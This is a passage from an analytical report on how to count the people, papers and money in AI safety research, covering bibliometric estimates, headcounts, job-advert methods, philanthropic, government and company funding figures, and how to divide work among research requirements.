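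ETO has published several editions of its estimate of AI safety research. *The state of global AI safety research* estimated about 30,000 safety articles for 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. The latest edition covers 2019 to 2024. According to ETO's *AI safety*, 11,829 articles from that period, or 21% of the total, had an American author, which implies about 56,000 articles in all.

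The latest share can be estimated in the same way. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine made up roughly 10% of AI research over the same years. That implies about two million AI articles in total, of which safety is a little under 3%. Both inputs are rounded, so the rise from 2% may be smaller than it looks.

The number of safety papers depends on how safety is defined. ETO includes research meant to make AI systems do their job with few harmful side effects in real-world use, which covers robustness, unwanted bias, alignment, and explainability (making a system's decisions understandable). It usually excludes public policy research and research agendas. It therefore counts a paper on racial bias in credit scoring, but not a plan for research on controlling systems more capable than people. Anyone who used these figures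 to assess requirements that depend on laws or treaties would find almost nobody working on them, because the definition excludes most of that work.

To apply the definition, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each as safety or not. CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them and agreed with the first label in 75% of cases. ETO then wrote 83 simple rules, most of them matching keywords or publication dates, and used them to train a classifier, a program that sorts articles into categories. In a test, according to ETO's *Documentation*, staff had also labelled as safety 73.1% of the articles that the classifier did, and the classifier identified 79.8% of the articles that staff had labelled as safety.

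These scores probably don't carry over to AI research as a whole. ETO chose articles to label partly from conferences and workshops relevant to safety, and the published scores imply that about three in ten of the test articles were safety papers. Among all AI papers the proportion is closer to one in thirty, so false alarms matter much more. If the classifier wrongly labelled just 1% of the other two million or so papers, it would add about 20,000 to the safety count, more than a third of the total. Removing them would bring safety's share below 2%.

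Counting papers at a fixed set of conferences avoids some of this uncertainty, because the total number of papers is known. *Whose Safety?* (2026) measures the share of safety and ethics research among the 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. The choice of conferences determines which research is counted. Machine learning conferences supplied 76.5% of the papers, and conferences on ethics and society supplied 2.5%. The count excludes safety research that was only posted online.

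ETO's counts also leave out articles published only in Chinese, so they do little to fill the gap in McAleese's list. ETO counts an article with authors at two universities once for each, so adding up the universities' totals counts some papers twice.

### From papers to people

A count of papers gives FTE only with an assumption about how much work goes into a paper:

FTE = papers per year × person-years of work per paper

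ETO's 56,000 articles over six years come to about 9,300 a year. The table shows what follows from four assumptions about how much work each paper took, counting all its authors' time.

| Person-years per paper | Implied FTE |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,300 |
| 0.5 | 4,700 |
| 1 | 9,300 |
| 2 | 18,700 |

These assumptions are all plausible, since a short workshop paper might take one student three months and a large experiment might occupy four people for half a year, but the highest estimate is eight times the lowest. Even the lowest is almost four times McAleese's 600 technical FTE, though much of that difference comes from ETO's wider definition.

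Counting authors doesn't solve the problem. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used keywords and then a language model to collect 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics, and found 20,690 different authors, or about 3.2 for every paper. This headcount counts a student who spent a year on a paper and a colleague who spent an afternoon on it equally, and it includes people who wrote one paper on the subject and moved on.

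The share of AI papers that are about safety can stand in for the share of AI researchers who work on safety only if safety researchers publish as often as everyone else. If 3% of AI papers are about safety but safety researchers publish half as often as others, they make up nearly 6% of AI researchers. If they publish twice as often, they make up about 1.5%.

Publishing habits also differ between kinds of employer. ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes Robert Bosch, a German engineering firm, with 93, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Baidu, in tenth place, had 76. The list doesn't show that Bosch has more safety staff than Anthropic. Companies also have good reason not to publish how they protect their model weights, so a count of papers might show almost no work on that requirement even if hundreds of engineers were doing it.

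Paper counts are more useful for finding researchers' names or for comparing similar topics within universities, where people publish in similar ways. According to its *Documentation*, ETO also releases its safety labels for use with OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Someone counting staff could select the labelled papers that meet a stricter definition and ask their authors how much of their time they spend on the requirement.

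### Labels that researchers choose

Google Scholar tags are a quick way to count researchers. McAleese reports 45 profiles tagged "AI governance" in 2022 and over 300 in 2025, which implies growth of about 88% a year. Some of these people are certainly new to the subject, but others may have worked on technology policy for years and added the tag once it became fashionable. This method also counts a doctoral student with one paper the same as a professor who runs a large group, and it leaves out researchers without a profile.

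Sampling the 300 tagged profiles would make the count more informative. Someone could choose 50 at random, read what each person has published in the last two years, and record who works on the requirement. If 20 of the 50 did, the best estimate would be 120 people, with a range of roughly 80 to 160. This estimate would still leave out researchers who never used the tag, and finding them would require searching papers.

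### Building a labour-market count

Someone counting safety workers across all employers could borrow a method from Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026). *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, their study for CSET, estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States build AI systems, as opposed to using them or having jobs that AI might change. CSET's earlier method, which counted everyone in selected occupations, gives nearly 28 million.

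Rathinam and Kinoshita counted every job that clearly contributes directly to the technical development of AI systems. When the contribution was doubtful, they counted the job only if it clearly needed specialist AI skills. Under this rule, a project manager on a team building an AI system counts, but a cloud database administrator doesn't.

Specialists applied the rule to 1,023 job adverts and found 230 AI development jobs. To get that many, the researchers had deliberately drawn extra adverts that mentioned AI or machine learning. They then wrote more than 60 rules for labelling a further 50,000 adverts automatically and trained a classifier on the results. In a test on 108 adverts it found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly included 7 of the other 63. (The report's table swaps the sizes of the two groups, but the percentages fit only this way round.)

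Adverts show whom employers want to hire, not whom they employ. To get from one to the other, Rathinam and Kinoshita made a calculation for each occupation and added up the results:

AI developers = (AI development adverts ÷ all adverts) × people employed

For example, 52% of the adverts for data scientists were for AI development. If the country had 200,000 data scientists, 104,000 of them would count as AI development staff. This assumes that an occupation's current staff do the same mix of work as its adverts describe. According to the report, nobody has tested this directly for AI jobs.

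ETO's *Updates to PATHWISE, our emerging technology talent tracking tool* describes an adaptation of the method for cybersecurity. Wiese, Rathinam and colleagues came closer to safety in *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, which analysed the ethics and governance skills that employers asked for in more than four million adverts. Adapting the method to AI safety would mean rewriting the question about contribution to refer to a specific requirement, such as "Does this job directly help to keep model weights from being stolen?" The count would then include a security engineer whose advert never mentioned AI safety and exclude a product manager whose advert had one line on responsible AI.

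Safety jobs are so rare that specialists might have to read thousands of adverts to find enough examples to train a classifier. The calculation by occupation is also too coarse for such small numbers. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the safety share of 519,000 AI developers would be about 500 people, nearly as many as McAleese's whole technical list. A count based on adverts would miss doctoral students, fellows and people who found their jobs through friends, because nobody advertised those positions.

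A count like this might give a rough national total for all safety work. For a requirement that perhaps twenty people in the world work on, asking their employers would be faster and more accurate.

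## Counting philanthropic, government and company money

A headcount mostly describes people already at work, whereas published money figures mix what funders have paid, what they have promised and guesses.

### Building a total from grant databases

Stephen McAleese, who made the two headcounts of AI safety organisations, also added up the funding in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which he published in 2023 and updated in January 2025. He cites rough earlier estimates of about $9 million for 2017, about $40 million for 2019 and, from the philosopher Toby Ord, $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

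McAleese relied mainly on the grant databases that some funders publish, especially that of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He counted only research on risks from advanced AI, which left out work on privacy, fairness or disinformation. For 2023 he arrived at about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is the investor Jaan Tallinn, and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, often to individuals, for a total of about $80 million. The Long-Term Future Fund figure is partly a guess, because the fund gave $6.67 million to all its causes and McAleese estimated AI safety's share at about two-thirds.

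Even with a good database, anyone counting grants has to decide which year each one belongs to. In 2021 Open Philanthropy awarded $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI for five years of work. A count of awards puts all $11 million in 2021, while a count of spending puts $2.2 million in each of the five years. McAleese counted awards, and he says this is why his yearly totals for Open Philanthropy fluctuate.

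Some awards never reach the recipient or have to be returned. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. McAleese estimated that it had given about $32 million to AI safety by August. He left out later donations because recipients had to return many of them, and he warned that even $32 million could be too high.

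He also left one gift off his chart. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, more than eight times what the three funds gave to AI safety in 2023. Counting the gift in 2021 would have credited the field with the money long before anyone spent it. The institute's published grants for 2025 totaled $7.08 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

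McAleese then estimated the spending that the databases leave out, which came to about $65 million for 2023. Roughly half of that was company spending. Another $20 million was in two funds that companies announced in the last ten weeks of the year, and one of them, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, gave out most of its $10 million in 2024 and 2025. Academic research was the hardest to estimate. His model gave figures from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on how much loosely related university work he included. He settled on $1 million, plus $10 million from a new government programme.

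### Granted, announced and inferred

Manifund runs a website where donors fund publicly proposed projects. The November 1, 2026 edition of its bulletin lists thirteen funders, whose rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Manifund says the numbers are often best guesses and gives the source of each in footnotes. The table uses those footnotes to separate money that funders have granted, money they have announced, and money that someone has inferred.

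| Funder | Granted | Announced | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M in 2025; $287M listed for 2026 by mid-October | $1B for 2026, for catastrophic risks of all kinds | |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60M in 2025, mostly other donors' money that it directed | $200M target for 2026, since removed from its website | $350M for 2026, in the July edition |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing for AI safety in 2025; no list yet for 2026 | Over $130M that it was finalising in June 2026 | $250M for 2026 |
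| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M in 2025 | $63.6M from its main 2026 round; three smaller rounds pending | |
| Macroscopic | $30M in 2025 | Up to $100M in 2026, for all its causes | |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $1.75M in 2025 and $2.77M in 2026, on Manifund's site | | $15M for 2025; $25M to $40M for 2026 |

Coefficient's 2025 figure looks the most reliable because it comes from public grant lists, but the lists change. The 2025 total for one of its two relevant funds fell from $97 million to $85 million over two weeks in September 2026, apparently because Coefficient had changed the date or category of some grants. The lists are also incomplete. Coefficient said in September that it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people into the field), but its main AI fund, which should cover more than those areas, lists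 only $324 million.

The gaps are larger for 2026. The $287 million omits three grants Coefficient has announced: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to the research group Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Adding them gives about $527 million, or $492 million with only one year of Redwood's grant. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes Redwood as running on a $36 million grant, which is probably one year of the $70 million.

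Even $527 million is only about half of the announced $1 billion. The rest may be in grants that Coefficient hasn't published or hasn't yet made, or it may be going to other catastrophic risks such as pandemics. Comparing the $1 billion with the $409 million for 2025 therefore exaggerates the growth in AI safety money by an unknown amount.

A funder's total giving is a useful check on its AI giving. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple who supply most of Coefficient's money, gave more than $600 million to all causes in fiscal 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. If $409 million of that went to AI and other catastrophic risks, it was about two-thirds of the total. That would be surprising, because the largest share of their giving so far has gone to global health. The likely explanation is that Coefficient lists a multi-year grant in full when it awards it, while the couple's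 total counts what they paid that year. Coefficient also directs some money from other donors.

The amount that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, gives depends heavily on whether one counts promises, approved grants or payments. The foundation committed $25 billion in October 2025 without giving a time frame, and in March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 it had granted $7.6 million. By late September 2026, according to figures that Manifund takes from the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, the foundation had announced commitments of $815 million, approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million.

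All of them cover every cause the foundation supports, including medical research. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported that the foundation's safety work falls under a programme called AI resilience, which also covers young people's use of AI and preparation for natural epidemics. The foundation still hasn't published a list of the programme's grants. Manifund's $250 million for 2026 is therefore an estimate of spending on a programme that is only partly about AI safety. It is based on $130 million that the foundation was still finalising in June.

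Announced amounts can also be too low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round and ended up recommending $63.13 million. One track, for which it had planned $2 million to $4 million, received $31.22 million. Moskovitz had joined Tallinn as a second donor and supplied almost half the money. The fund has lowered the total by about $1.4 million since publishing it.

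Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million. Manifund counts the whole sum, although Macroscopic also supports animal welfare and work on democracy. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund publishes no yearly totals, so almost everything in its row is an estimate. The table lists $40 million in giving for 2026, while the fund reports having raised "more than" $30 million since 2023. These figures could both be right, but the row needs checking with the fund.

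### Doubling Longview's half-year

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. In July 2026 the bulletin's compiler had no figure for what Longview would direct that year and worked one out from its website. The site's running total of money moved to AI risk reduction since 2018 had stood at $89 million at the end of 2025 and at $266 million in June. The compiler took the rise as half a year's giving and doubled it:

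($266M − $89M) × 2 = $354M

That edition's table rounded this to $350 million, which made Longview the second-largest funder in the field. But Longview had directed just over $60 million to AI safety in all of 2025, so the calculation implied that it had moved nearly three times as much in six months.

The older total of $89 million looks doubtful. A Longview employee wrote that the 2025 figure was more than double that of 2024, so 2024 must have been below about $30 million. Those two years could account for the entire total, leaving almost nothing for 2018 to 2023. More likely, the website was out of date at the end of 2025 and the June figure included money from earlier.

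If the $89 million excluded all of 2025, $60 million of the rise came in that year and $117 million in the first half of 2026. Doubling the half-year figure gives $234 million for 2026, which is much closer to the $200 million target for that year in Longview's hiring materials. The November edition uses that target instead. Longview has since taken the page down and now says only that it expects 2026 to be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

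Doubling a first-half total is unreliable in any case, because it assumes donors give evenly through the year, and many give in December for tax reasons. A single large donor could also account for much of a high first-half total. Anyone who annualises a running total should look up both readings in a web archive and find out when the organisation last updated them.

### One dollar in several totals

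Double counting is easy to miss when a funder supports a group that makes its own grants, such as BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work. Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025. By November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants totaling $9.15 million, almost all of them that year. It has raised $71 million in total, so if it draws on its donors in proportion, about 36% of the money it granted, or $3.3 million, came from Coefficient and would be counted twice.

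The remedy is to subtract what the funders on the list gave one another:

Total = everything the funders gave − what they received from other funders on the list

To avoid counting the same money twice, McAleese removed Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, which came to $3.1 million in 2023. He estimated that the fund gave $4.3 million to AI safety that year, so most of that could have been money he had already counted.

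BlueDot's case is harder because Coefficient's grant is in the 2025 total and BlueDot's small grants are in the 2026 total, so subtracting within one year doesn't remove the double counting. Anyone counting would have to spread the $25.6 million grant over its three years, about $8.5 million a year, and find out how much of it BlueDot spends on its own staff and courses.

Some overlaps are known exactly. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund's website. These grants made up $1.75 million of the $5.9 million that passed through the site in 2025, and $2.77 million of the $7.05 million in 2026, up to November. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left and put around $2 million of it into Lightcone Commons, a new scheme through which several donors make grants together. That $2 million appears twice in the bulletin, in the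 $45 million for Lightcone Commons and in the $4 million for the closed fund's successor.

Manifund warns that some money may be counted in more than one row and thinks this doesn't substantially change the overall picture. That holds for the total, because these cases add up to perhaps $8 million out of $1.85 billion. But repeats could be a large part of the count for a requirement funded mostly by small grants, such as helping people move into the field.

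Totals that recipients publish overlap almost completely with the funders' totals. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to one research organisation from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, each of which will have counted its own share. The announcement can show whether a funder's list omits anything, but its $30 million shouldn't be added to the funders' totals.

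Joint calls for proposals cause a similar problem, because the same money can be counted once for each funder. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org jointly offered up to $10 million for research on how several AI systems behave together. Recording the full $10 million under each of the five funders would give a total of $50 million.

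Some sums that appear to overlap are separate. Open Philanthropy lists a $15.96 million general support grant to Longview in October 2024. That grant pays for Longview's operations, whereas the $60 million that Longview reports for 2025 is mostly other people's money that it directed. A count can include both, as long as Longview has not regranted any of the operating grant.

Coefficient and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, invest in some for-profit companies working on AI and biosecurity. By default they then donate their shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in companies that their AI policy grants might affect. According to the charity, Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The cash goes to an AI company and the shares go to a health charity, so the same dollars could be counted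 under both causes. A search limited to grants labelled as AI would miss all of them.

### Government money

Governments usually announce a total for several years, and sometimes they don't state the period. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, the team that became the UK's AI Security Institute. The annual figure is £100 million if that money was for one year and about £33 million if it was for three. The institute's current annual spending may not be close to either figure.

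Yearly government spending figures have to come from budget documents. The UK institute's money is in the accounts of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST, the American standards agency, and is funded through its budget. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. In each case the counter should separate staff, research grants and computing, because grants will often appear again in university accounts and staff will already be in the headcount.

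Staff numbers give a rough check on such a figure. McAleese's 2025 lists have 75 full-time-equivalent staff at the UK institute. At £150,000 each a year, including office and overheads, they would cost about £11 million. If the accounts show several times that, most of the money must be going on computing, contractors and grants.

Research programmes need the same treatment. The table converts four of them to annual sums where their terms allow it.

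| Programme | Headline | Period | Per year | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation, AI safety research | $20M | 2023 and 2024 | $10M, of which $7.5M was public | University and nonprofit research |
| UK doctoral training centres in AI | £117M | Four-year degrees | £29M at most | PhD places in many areas of AI |
| UK Alignment Project | Over £27M | Not stated | Unknown | Research grants, some with computing |
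| Nvidia's pledge to UK research | $250M | Five years | $50M | Computing for research on the safety and security of AI agents |

Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the National Science Foundation's $20 million programme, so a total that includes both the programme and Open Philanthropy's grants counts $2.5 million a year twice. McAleese's figure of $11 million for academic research in 2023 includes the programme's full $10 million for that year.

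A scope rule can exclude most of the funding for the British doctoral centres. The government wanted PhD students in seven priority areas, including health, agriculture, defence and the creative industries, and only one was responsible and trustworthy AI. If each area received an equal share, responsible and trustworthy AI would get about £4 million a year, some of which would fund students working on fairness or privacy.

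The Alignment Project is a government programme with substantial private funding. The UK institute runs it, and its backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. OpenAI added $7.5 million in February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. That is about 22% of the programme's £27 million at the exchange rate in the article. The same $7.5 million could be counted as company spending, as British public spending, or as income for Renaissance Philanthropy, the nonprofit that administers OpenAI's grant. It could also be counted again at the universities that receive it in grants of £50,000 to £1 million each.

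Nvidia's $250 million is its own valuation of computing that it will provide, so an estimate of the cost to Nvidia should be lower. The value to researchers can be measured by what they would have paid for the same computing elsewhere.

American programmes can also belong to several agencies. AI Forge, which funds university research on interpretability, robustness and controlling AI systems, is a joint programme of the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its current awards are about $1.5 million each for one year, so ten would total about $15 million. Someone counting agency by agency might include that sum three times.

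### What companies disclose about safety spending

Companies publish even less about money than about staff. Anthropic had to describe its business in detail before selling shares to the public, but its draft prospectus gave no figure for safety research, according to The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company did warn investors that safety research competes with model development for computing, money and skilled researchers.

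To fill this gap, McAleese multiplied the size of each company's safety team by the typical salary, then doubled the result to cover pensions, offices, travel and computing. He based the doubling on the tax returns of two nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where total expenses were 1.6 times wages, and Redwood Research, where they were 3.3 times wages. For 2023 he estimated a total of $32 million across Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company called Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

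Applying the same method to his 2025 headcounts gives about $45 million for the three largest: 30 people at $400,000, 15 at $600,000 and 40 at $600,000. Anthropic's 40 people account for $24 million of that. Using Glass.ai's wider count of 119 safety staff, Anthropic's figure would be $71 million.

A nonprofit's ratio of expenses to wages is a poor guide to computing costs at a company with some of the world's largest computer clusters, and McAleese thought his estimate was probably too low for this reason. Anthropic has since reported that in a sample week in July 2026, safety received 6% of the computing that the company devoted to AI research and development, and 12% of the part that went to research driven by AI systems.

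Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* makes it possible to convert safety's 6% share into dollars. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Subtracting the cost of serving customers ($2.38 billion) and an upper estimate for free users ($0.64 billion) leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Six percent of that is about $356 million in six months, or roughly $710 million a year.

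This is thirty times the $24 million from the staff method, and more than the bulletin's thirteen funders gave in total in 2025. The estimate is uncertain, though. It relies on one week, which may not be typical, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. The 6% also refers to research and development, whereas the $5.93 billion includes Anthropic's own everyday use of its models. If only half of the $5.93 billion went to research and development, the annual figure falls to about $355 million. But even a quarter of the estimate would be far more than the staff method gives, so a count of company money that ignores computing probably misses most of it.

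Company grants to outsiders are easier to find, but what a company pays can still differ from what it announces. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside safety research. Its nonprofit's tax filing for the following year shows $7.6 million in grants of every kind. Observer identifies one of these, $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, as part of the programme. The company may have paid the programme's other grants itself, in which case they wouldn't appear in the filing.

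### The claim that capability spending is thousands of times larger

People who argue that AI safety is neglected often compare spending on it with spending on making AI more capable, and some put the ratio at thousands to one in favor of capabilities. Whether that is right depends on which spending is counted in each category.

Writers usually use investment in the whole AI industry as the numerator of the ratio. Tuna told Forbes India that hundreds of billions of dollars were going into making AI more capable. The smallest available denominator is a strict estimate of philanthropy. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026), a scenario model of future donations, starts from $0.22 billion for 2025. The table divides $300 billion, a stand-in for "hundreds of billions", by several measures of safety spending, then does the same for Anthropic alone.

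| Capability spending | Safety spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $300B across the industry | $0.22B, strict philanthropy in 2025 | About 1,400 to 1 |
| $300B across the industry | $0.57B, the thirteen funders in 2025 | About 530 to 1 |
| $300B across the industry | $1.85B, the same funders' expected total for 2026 | About 160 to 1 |
| Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use, $11.9B a year | $24M, its technical safety staff | About 490 to 1 |
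| Anthropic's other research computing | Its safety computing, 6% of the total | About 16 to 1 |

Only the first row has a ratio in the thousands, because it compares all industry investment with donations from a few charitable donors and leaves out company and government spending on safety. Some of that investment also pays for serving customers. At Anthropic in the first half of 2026, up to a third of the computing bill went to serving paying customers and free users.

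The last two rows both describe Anthropic, but their ratios differ by a factor of thirty because the fourth compares computing with staff costs, while the fifth compares spending on computing alone. Since most of the money goes to computing, the fifth row's 16 to 1 is the fairer comparison for Anthropic, though there are doubts about its sample week and its definition of safety. The ratio may not hold for the industry, because Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned with safety and other companies may spend a smaller share on it.

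A better estimate for the industry would add company safety spending, including computing, to the philanthropic and public totals, and would subtract the cost of serving customers from the spending they are compared with. The ratio would probably be somewhere between tens and hundreds to one, which is still a very large gap without being overstated tenfold.

### How quickly a money count goes out of date

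Between its July and November editions, Manifund's total for 2026 rose only slightly, from about $1.8 billion to about $1.85 billion, but almost every part of it changed. Longview fell from $350 million to $200 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $30 million to $64 million, Lightcone Commons from $20 million to $45 million, and BlueDot from $4 million to $11 million. The Astralis Foundation, which funds safety work in Europe and Asia and expects to raise and commit about $100 million in 2026, appeared only in the later table. The errors happened to cancel in the total, but they would have misled anyone using the July edition to find out who pays for a particular kind of work.

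Totals for past years also change as funders add old grants to their databases. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database showed $0.3 million for 2026 in mid-October and $0.69 million two weeks later, after the fund added seven old grants. The same database lists 700 grants for the fund's whole history, but a chart in its page data has 823, which total $4.9 million more. A recent year in a grant database will usually look smaller than it was, so comparing it with earlier, more complete years may show a decline that never happened.

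Much more money may be coming. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, Stan reported in September 2026. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated at least $37 billion a year in a widely read post that May. Both estimates cover all charitable causes.

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, a Chinese-language report that draws on Fortune magazine, values the founders' pledge at about $150 billion, probably because the share price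 had risen. The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, so each $1 rise in the share price adds $1.35 billion to the value of their pledge, more than twice what the thirteen funders gave in 2025.

The listing documents describe these pledges as voluntary and revocable, with no dates or recipients. The founders may also use donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants later. Someone counting donations could easily record a gift when the shares enter such an account, years before any charity receives the money.

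Chuzeville estimates how much money would reach AI safety after allowing for when donors can sell, how fast they give and which causes they choose. In the model's main scenario, yearly funding for strict AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028. The field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion of that in 2028 and could not use the full amount until 2033. Chuzeville presents the figures as scenarios that depend on explicit assumptions about valuations, donors and the field's capacity.

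Some of those assumptions already look doubtful. The model put the founders' pool at $78.3 billion in July, compared with $112 billion at the listing. In the model, the whole field also receives about as much in 2027 as Coefficient alone gave in 2025, by the bulletin's count, and the most it could use well in 2028 is half of what Manifund expects funders to give in 2026. Chuzeville's narrower definition of AI safety must explain part of the difference. The rest suggests that either the model underestimates how quickly the field can spend, or funders are committing money in 2026 that recipients will take years to use.

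One reason to expect delays is that few people decide on these grants. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) puts the number at 30 to 60 worldwide. With $1.85 billion to give, each would be responsible for $31 million to $62 million a year. With $6.84 billion, each would be responsible for over $110 million, unless funders hire many more grantmakers.

The money could also fail to arrive. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter thought the chance was "not that low" and cited an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A fall of that size would cut the founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, who provide much of the current funding, are also heavily exposed to AI, so their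 funding might shrink at the same time.

Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Any funding count completed before then will need redoing by that summer, starting with the funders whose figures are based on a target or a guess.

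## Dividing people and money among requirements

To learn whether any single requirement is short of staff, an analyst has to divide the 1,100 people McAleese counted among a list of requirements, using an allocation rule. The choice of list and rule can change the number of people assigned to a requirement far more than a mistake in one headcount can.

### What goes in the rows

Most detailed maps of technical work use research agendas as rows. An agenda is a body of work with similar aims and methods. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which Coefficient Giving funded, sorts a year of technical work into about 70 of them. Because such a list is built from existing work, a requirement that nobody works on never gets a row. A list of agendas can therefore show that few people work on a requirement, but not that nobody does.

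Rows can also be types of organisation. McAleese's non-technical list works this way, and its 489 FTE divide into 223 in governance, 161 in research, 79 in advocacy, 20 in forecasting, 5 in whistleblower support and 1 in "watchdog". That one person, at AI Lab Watch, is probably an undercount of those who check whether AI companies keep their safety promises. When Arb Research compares the companies, it uses safety scores from SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute as well as AI Lab Watch. McAleese lists SaferAI under research, with 14 FTE, and the Future of Life Institute under advocacy, with 10. His list omits the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors technology companies.

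The distribution changes again when agendas are sorted by kind of risk. Arb Research tags most agendas with its best guess at the problems they would help to solve, using a list by the researcher David Dalrymple. Twenty-six agendas are tagged with the risk that a superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors, and three with the risk that someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first. The second count may understate the work on that risk, because the obvious remedies are laws and agreements between governments, and the review leaves out policy.

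A list can show that nobody is working on a requirement only if it starts from what has to happen. *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI* tries to chart the work that people are doing or should be doing, and how the parts connect. Its author, who had been learning about the field for 6 to 12 months, hoped that others could use the map to find missing pieces but didn't try to find any. The post does mention shortages that others have reported, including shortages of mentors and people with management skills, which a list of research agendas would leave out.

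A list that starts from a plan is open to dispute because people disagree about the plan. Someone who expects governments to halt the most advanced AI projects would list inspections and treaties, while someone who expects companies to align their own systems would list tests and training methods. Both could count the same field correctly and find different requirements with no people or money. Whoever does the count should therefore publish the plan along with the list.

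### How finely to divide the list

Suppose someone counts 60 FTE working on tests for dangerous capabilities and calls any requirement with fewer than ten FTE neglected. The tests look well staffed if they count as one requirement. If the person counting splits them into twelve requirements, one for each capability, each might have five FTE and look neglected, even though the same people are doing the same work.

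Published lists differ by about this much. McAleese puts evaluations in a single category with 100 FTE, while Arb Research divides them into 12 agendas. Spread evenly, the 100 FTE would come to about eight per agenda. Someone who overlooked this difference could describe evaluations as either one of the best-staffed areas or a collection of thinly staffed ones.

The rows also change over time. In 2025 Arb Research replaced its top-level division between control and understanding with one between "black-box" work, which studies a model's behaviour from outside, and "white-box" work, which looks inside. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the team also split and merged many agendas while working, and the taxonomy is specific to that year. A row may therefore shrink from one edition to the next because it lost researchers or only because its definition narrowed.

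One way to decide whether to split a row is to ask whether success in one half would leave the other undone. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't show whether the model hides its abilities during tests. A developer needs to know both, so each should have its own row.

Researchers who reverse engineer a model try to work out the steps of its internal computation, while those who use sparse coding break its internal activity into simpler features that people can interpret. Both are ways of finding out what a model is doing inside, so if the requirement is to detect hidden goals, it may not matter if one method has fifty people and the other has five, unless the popular method is likely to fail. This could happen, since Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for a leading sparse coding technique in 2025 and gave it lower priority.

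Some rows are small because they are defined narrowly. McAleese and Arb Research both have a row for brain-like AGI, an approach to safety based on how the human brain produces social instincts, and the only researcher either of them names there is Steve Byrnes. A row defined by one person's ideas will usually contain about one person. Its size shows that few people share the approach, but it doesn't show that a safety requirement is unmet.

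### One label per organisation

McAleese estimated staff mostly from websites, assigned each technical organisation to one category, and counted all its staff in that category. The table adds up the 604 active FTE in his corrected list.

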